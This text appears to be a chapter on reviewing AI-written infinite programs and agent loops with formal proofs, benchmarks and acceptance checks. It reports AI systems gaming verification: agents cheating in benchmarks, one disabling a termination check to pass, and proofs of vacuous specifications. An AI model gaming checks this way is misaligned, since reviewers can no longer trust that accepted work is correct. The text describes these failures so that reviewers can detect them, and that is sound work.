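A compiler checks a server the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so a reviewer of AI-written code can use every method described so far. An AI system can write long proofs with little human effort, so the reviewer can ask for more of them. But it can also keep trying until the compiler accepts the program, which may pass for a bad reason, such as a disabled check or a theorem too weak to matter.

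### Finding a proof and checking one

No algorithm can decide productivity for every program, but checking a finished proof that a program is productive is much easier. The proof is a finite text, and the checker compares each step with the rules of the logic until it reaches the end or finds an error.

This helps with sound programs that the guardedness check rejects. For the server that searches for its answer by trial and error, an AI system could prove that the candidates include an answer to every request and use that fact in a contractivity proof. For other rejected programs, it could work out the input requirements for Coco, the library by Kim and colleagues. As provers improve, reviewers can accept more programs without changing the checker or trusting the author. Some programs will remain unproven, because no sound proof system can prove every productive program productive.

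A model's prediction about whether a loop terminates is much weaker evidence than a proof. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested how well models predict whether C programs terminate. When a model predicted that a program would run forever, it also had to describe the endless run as a finite graph of program states and transitions, which a verifier could check. The predictions were often right, but the models frequently failed to produce a valid graph.

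### What AI systems can prove so far

DafnyBench tests a small part of the work, filling in the hints that a verifier needs. It contains 782 programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier searches for proofs automatically. The best model passed about 68% when the benchmark appeared, and the best in a later evaluation, reported in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), passed about 89%. In the vericoding benchmark, models write a whole program and its proof from a formal specification. It has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Lean was the hardest of the three, with a pass rate of 27% at release.

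*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean repositories with several modules each, instead of on single functions. Agents had 90 minutes to write the functions and prove every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. The specifications it left unproved typically depended on a few shared invariants that it never found. Newer models have since overtaken the models tested.

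Some agents made their task easier by replacing a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one. In five such cases, they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. A reviewer of a long-running program can encourage the same substitution. If an AI system submits a loop with an ingenious productivity proof, the reviewer can ask for a version with a plain counter, which the guardedness check accepts without proof.

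AI systems have also helped to verify software that has to keep running. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on seven specifications for key-value stores spread over several machines. Standard coding agents met two of them, while a system built for the purpose met all seven, at an average of 6.8 hours and $106 per specification.

The largest example is xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it in 102 days and found 11 bugs in it. AI agents helped them write about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. They didn't have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them. But they designed the overall plan and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. Their theorem covers only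 safety, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it produces output.

In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first benchmark with temporal tasks, including liveness. They started from TLA+, in which engineers describe systems as state machines whose runs may be infinite, and translated the descriptions into Verus. Eleven models tried to prove 40 properties, ten of each of four types. In one of the two translations tested, the models together succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other types. GPT-5.6 Terra solved all ten safety tasks but only four of the ten liveness tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved every task, so the benchmark is already too easy for the strongest models.

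These tasks concern descriptions of systems, and the models don't write programs that run. None of the benchmarks above includes writing a codata program that must pass a productivity check. They use Dafny, Lean and Verus, and there seem to be no comparable figures for Agda or Idris. Ye and colleagues name concurrent and temporal protocols as the main class missing from their benchmark. The termination tests include C programs that run forever, but treat that as a defect. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives only a worked example of a coinductive proof in Rocq, for a theorem that bisimilar infinite trees have the same label at every position.

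### Six checks for an agent that makes 20 model calls

Consider an agent whose session never ends. It reads a request, calls a language model up to 20 times, may use a tool after each call, and replies. It also remembers earlier requests. People write the behaviour type first:

```
data Phase = Idle | Owing Nat Nat   -- model calls left, tool calls left

data Command : Phase -> Type where
  Read  : Command Idle
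  Model : Prompt -> Command (Owing (m + 1) t)
  Tool  : Action -> Command (Owing m (t + 1))
  Reply : Answer -> Command (Owing m t)

next Idle              Read      req = Owing 20 20
next (Owing (m + 1) t) (Model p) out = Owing m t
next (Owing m (t + 1)) (Tool a)  res = Owing m t
next (Owing m t)       (Reply a) ok  = Idle
```

`Agent` is the codata type of trees over these commands, built like `Server`. Suppose an AI system then submits this program:

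```
agent : History -> Agent Idle
agent h = Do Read (\req -> work 20 (add req h))

work : (n : Nat) -> History -> Agent (Owing n n)
work 0       h = Do (Reply giveUp) (\ok -> agent h)
work (n + 1) h = Do (Model (prompt h)) (\out ->
                   case parse out of
                     Final ans -> Do (Reply ans) (\ok -> agent (add ans h))
                     Act a     -> Do (Tool a) (\res -> work n (add res h)))
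```

`parse` turns the model's text into a final answer or a tool action. The program looks reasonable, and every self-reference is under a `Do`. A reviewer should still send it back:

| Check | Requirement | Verdict on the first submission |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour type | people fix it in advance; it has no silent steps and limits every kind of call | pass |
| Compiler settings | the reviewer's own build turns on the strict options | pass |
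| Disabled checks | none, and the types and theorem statements are unchanged | fail: `parse` is marked `TERMINATING` |
| Work between replies | time and memory have known limits | fail: the history grows forever |
| Invariants | the AI system proves the statements that people chose | fail: the model can trigger any tool action |
| Driver | people have read it, and every outside call has a time limit | fail: a model call can't report a timeout |

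The behaviour type has to count tool calls as well as model calls. If `Tool` left the phase unchanged, the compiler would accept an agent that calls the model once and then calls tools forever, because that agent makes at most 20 model calls.

The compiler settings belong in the reviewer's build script, because an author can leave them out of a source file. For Agda this means the `--safe` option.

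`parse` fails the third check because it skips spaces and then calls itself on the rest of the text, which the termination checker can't verify is shorter. The AI system therefore switched the check off, so safe mode rejects the file. Adding an argument that counts down from the length of the text fixes this.

Reviewers should expect such shortcuts. In Vero, the grader rejected the best agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent left unproved. Strelbytska and colleagues use two automatic defences. One rejects any submission that changes the original problem. The other rejects every new marker that lets an author assume a fact without proof, even one hidden in a macro. They also run the AI system and the script that accepts its work under different user accounts, so the system can't approve its own proof. Ye and colleagues copy only the parts an agent may edit into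 a fresh version of the project, and accept only axioms from a fixed list.

On the fourth check, the agent limits its response time but not its memory use. It replies after at most 20 model calls and 20 tool calls. With limits of 60 seconds for a model call and 30 for a tool call, these take at most 20 × 60 + 20 × 30 = 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. But `add` never removes anything from the history, and `prompt` uses all of it. Memory use therefore grows for as long as the session lasts, and the prompts grow until the model can't accept them. To fix this, `add` can keep only the newest 50 entries and cut each to 10,000 characters, which limits the history in any prompt to 500,000 characters.

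For the fifth check, suppose the chosen invariant is that the agent uses only tool actions from an approved list. The proof gets stuck at `Do (Tool a)`, because `a` comes from the model and could be anything. The AI system has to add a test:

```
Act a -> if allowed a then Do (Tool a) (\res -> work n (add res h))
                      else Do (Reply refused) (\ok -> agent h)
```

The coinductive proof now succeeds. Its invariant contains `agent h` for every history `h`, `work n h` for every `n` and `h`, and the programs that follow each model call. The part after `Model` is a function of the response, so the proof has to cover every text a model could return. The theorem therefore holds even if the model is faulty or someone has manipulated it.

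For the last check, people change the response to `Model` from `Text` to `Maybe Text` so that the driver can report a timeout, and the AI system adds a `Nothing` case to `work`. With these repairs, the agent passes.

A change like this can break proofs about the old type. Proof repair tools rewrite programs and proofs after some changes to data types. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (Plante, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory behind these tools to codata. No tool handles codata yet, so the AI system may have to redo some of its proofs.

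### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can pass every automatic check and still establish very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured this for AI-written Dafny programs in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no stated requirement on their result. For these, Dafny checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answer was correct.

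Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a definition in the separate specification. This figure overstates the problem, because a program can also include a meaningful guarantee in its own code. The 94.7% figure is stronger evidence of the problem.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which makes every program refer to its specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. To show how this can happen, they describe a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only a result of at least zero, the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

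Specifications for endless programs can be weak in less obvious ways. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) proves in Rocq that Mashin, a commercial system for AI workflows, acts only with permission. A workflow is an interaction tree whose events include model calls and web requests. Mashin runs four checks, including one for permission, before every real action. If a check refuses, the workflow continues as `spin`, the tree that takes silent steps forever, so whoever is waiting for the workflow gets no answer. McCann calls this correct because a refused action then has no effects.

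The safety predicate is coinductive and carries a flag that starts as false. A real action is allowed only when the flag is true. Any check sets the flag to true, whether it grants or refuses permission, and nothing resets it. So the predicate holds even for a workflow that makes one check, ignores the refusal and then acts forever without checking again. Mashin doesn't behave this way, because it wraps every action in its own checks, but the same theorem could still hold for a later version that did. A stronger predicate would set the flag only when all four checks succeed and clear it after each action.

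Reading the proof wouldn't reveal a gap in the specification, because the proof is correct. A reviewer can look for gaps by writing a few bad programs on purpose and checking whether the specification excludes them. For the 20-call agent, one bad program could use a tool that isn't on the list, and another could send one client's answer to somebody else. The invariant about tools excludes the first program but not the second, so the reviewer needs another invariant.

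### Counting the steps of an agent loop

Most developers of AI agents describe an agent in a configuration file rather than with behaviour types. The file names a model, some tools and perhaps a maximum number of steps. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) gives such files a precise meaning by translating them into a small typed language, where an agent loop becomes `fix n body`. The body receives the current text and a reference to the same loop with the limit lowered to n − 1. When the limit reaches 0, the loop returns its input unchanged.

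Liu also built a tool that looks for faults in configuration files and ran it on 835 of them from GitHub. It classed 94.1% as structurally incomplete, mostly because they didn't declare a way to stop or lacked instructions for the model. Agents with incomplete configurations may still work, because developers often supply the missing parts in Python code. When Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand, only 27 were real, a precision of 54%. When the tool also read the Python code, its precision rose to 96% on this sample and 100% on a larger one. Eighty-eight configurations had no visible way to stop, neither a step limit nor a tool for ending the loop.

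Liu's termination theorem states that a loop with limit n finishes after at most n unfoldings, provided every model and tool call returns. The published proof assumes that the body calls the loop at most once per unfolding. The typing rule doesn't require this. It requires only that the body turn a function from some type to itself into another function of the same kind, which this one does:

```
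body = \self -> \x -> self (self (model x))
```

Let U(n) be the number of times the loop unfolds for the limit n, with U(0) = 0. For any larger limit, the loop unfolds once and then runs two loops with the limit n − 1, so U(n) = 1 + 2 × U(n − 1). This gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 for the limits 1 to 4, and U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1 in general. For n = 20, the loop unfolds 1,048,575 times.

The loop still terminates, but the stated bound is wrong, and so is the cost bound Liu derives from it. At Liu's example price of one cent per model call, a loop with a limit of 20 should cost at most $0.20, but this one costs $10,485.75. The cost theorem also allows one outside call per step, although an ordinary step makes two, a model call and a tool call. Liu's own validation gives 40 calls for 20 steps.

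Ordinary agent loops respect the limit on unfoldings because each branch of their body calls the loop at most once. For other loops, Liu's typing rule would have to enforce that condition. The behaviour type of the 20-call agent avoids the problem by storing the number of remaining calls in the phase. Each model call lowers that number, no matter how the program calls itself, and only a new request restores it.

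Limits can also improve an agent's results. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about texts too long to read at once. In the existing method, the model writes code that splits up the text and calls the model again, and the model also controls when the process stops. The paper's replacement, λ-RLM, gives this control to a planner and a fixed library of functions, and calls the model only on pieces short enough to read. If the planner splits a text of 128,000 tokens into four parts, and each part into four again, there are 16 pieces of 8,000 tokens. The number of model calls is known before the run starts. The guarantee of termination depends on every split producing smaller pieces.

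Roy and colleagues compared the two methods using nine models on four kinds of task. λ-RLM won 29 of the 36 comparisons. It raised average accuracy by up to 21.9 percentage points and ran up to 4.1 times faster.

### Should an AI program be built to halt?

These limits all apply to work on a single request or question. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) go further in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, arguing that an AI system as a whole should always reach a final state. Because no program can decide, for every AI system, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard, they want developers to build systems from parts with proven properties.

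One construction by Melo and colleagues is a filter that checks each finished output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. The filter works only if the system finishes an output. A language model on its own always stops, because the software around it limits the length of its answers. Inside an agent loop without a limit, it may run forever without finishing an output. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state, or a penalty for continuing that eventually outweighs any reward.

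The best argument for halting is that harm can build up. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The broom is productive, since each bucket arrives after finitely many steps, and no single bucket does any damage. A person could prove that the water stays below the basin's rim, but only if they thought to check this, whereas a step limit stops the broom even if nobody anticipated the flood.

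Server developers can reply that the filter needs each output to be finite, but not the whole run. The 20-call agent finishes a reply after at most 40 outside calls, and a filter can check each reply before the agent sends it. Stopping is dangerous for some programs, such as flight controllers. If the operator restarts a halted agent with its memory intact, the series of sessions behaves like one endless session.

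A formal guarantee that a program halts may also mean little in practice. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but a program running a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to reach it. Halting makes alignment decidable, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't make a system aligned, and checking alignment may still take too long.

Operators can get most of the benefit from a driver with fuel. The agent issues at most 42 commands per request, including `Read` and `Reply`, so 420,000 units of fuel last for at least 10,000 requests. When the fuel runs out, the driver stops until a person has looked at the logs and renewed it. The agent's code and proofs stay the same.

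A more radical objection is that neither halting nor productivity matters much, because the danger comes from what the model returns. Suppose the approved list allows the agent to send emails. The model can write a message that defrauds a customer, and the agent will send it on time, within its limits and without violating any property proved about it. A program that makes one model call and halts could do the same. On this view, reviewers spend their effort on a few dozen lines of loop code while the decisions that matter happen inside the model.

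This is right about where the danger comes from, but the proofs about the agent hold for every text the model could return, so they limit the damage even if the model is hostile. How much they limit it depends on which tools are on the approved list. If the tools can only search a public catalogue, the main remaining risk is misleading replies. The proofs rule out almost no harm if one of the tools can run arbitrary commands on a computer.

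### Code that the agent writes later

Many agents write programs and run them. A proof about the agent covers the decision to run a program, but not what the program does. The program might never finish. It might also call the model without limit, or start a second agent that nobody has reviewed.

A cautious design gives the agent a small language whose interpreter returns a `Delay`. `runFor` then stops every program after a fixed number of steps, and a program can perform only the actions the language offers. λ-RLM's fixed library is a restriction of this kind. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything the language's designers left out.

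Alternatively, each new program could go through the same acceptance procedure. The compiler settings, the search for disabled checks and the proof checking can all be automated. A person must still choose the theorem unless the agent writes its own specifications, in which case the reviewer must expect vacuous specifications like those that Vempaty and colleagues found.

The third approach is to run the program in a sandbox and prove that the sandbox confines it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did this for xv6. Their sandbox blocks the system calls for opening, linking and deleting files, creating directories and devices, and killing other processes. The theorem covers any program a user runs inside it, including one that nobody has verified. Such a program can't damage the kernel, and it can change only files already open when it started. But it may print anything on the console, and from then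 until the next restart the theorem doesn't cover console output. If an agent includes such a program's output in a reply, the reply needs the same scrutiny as text from a model.
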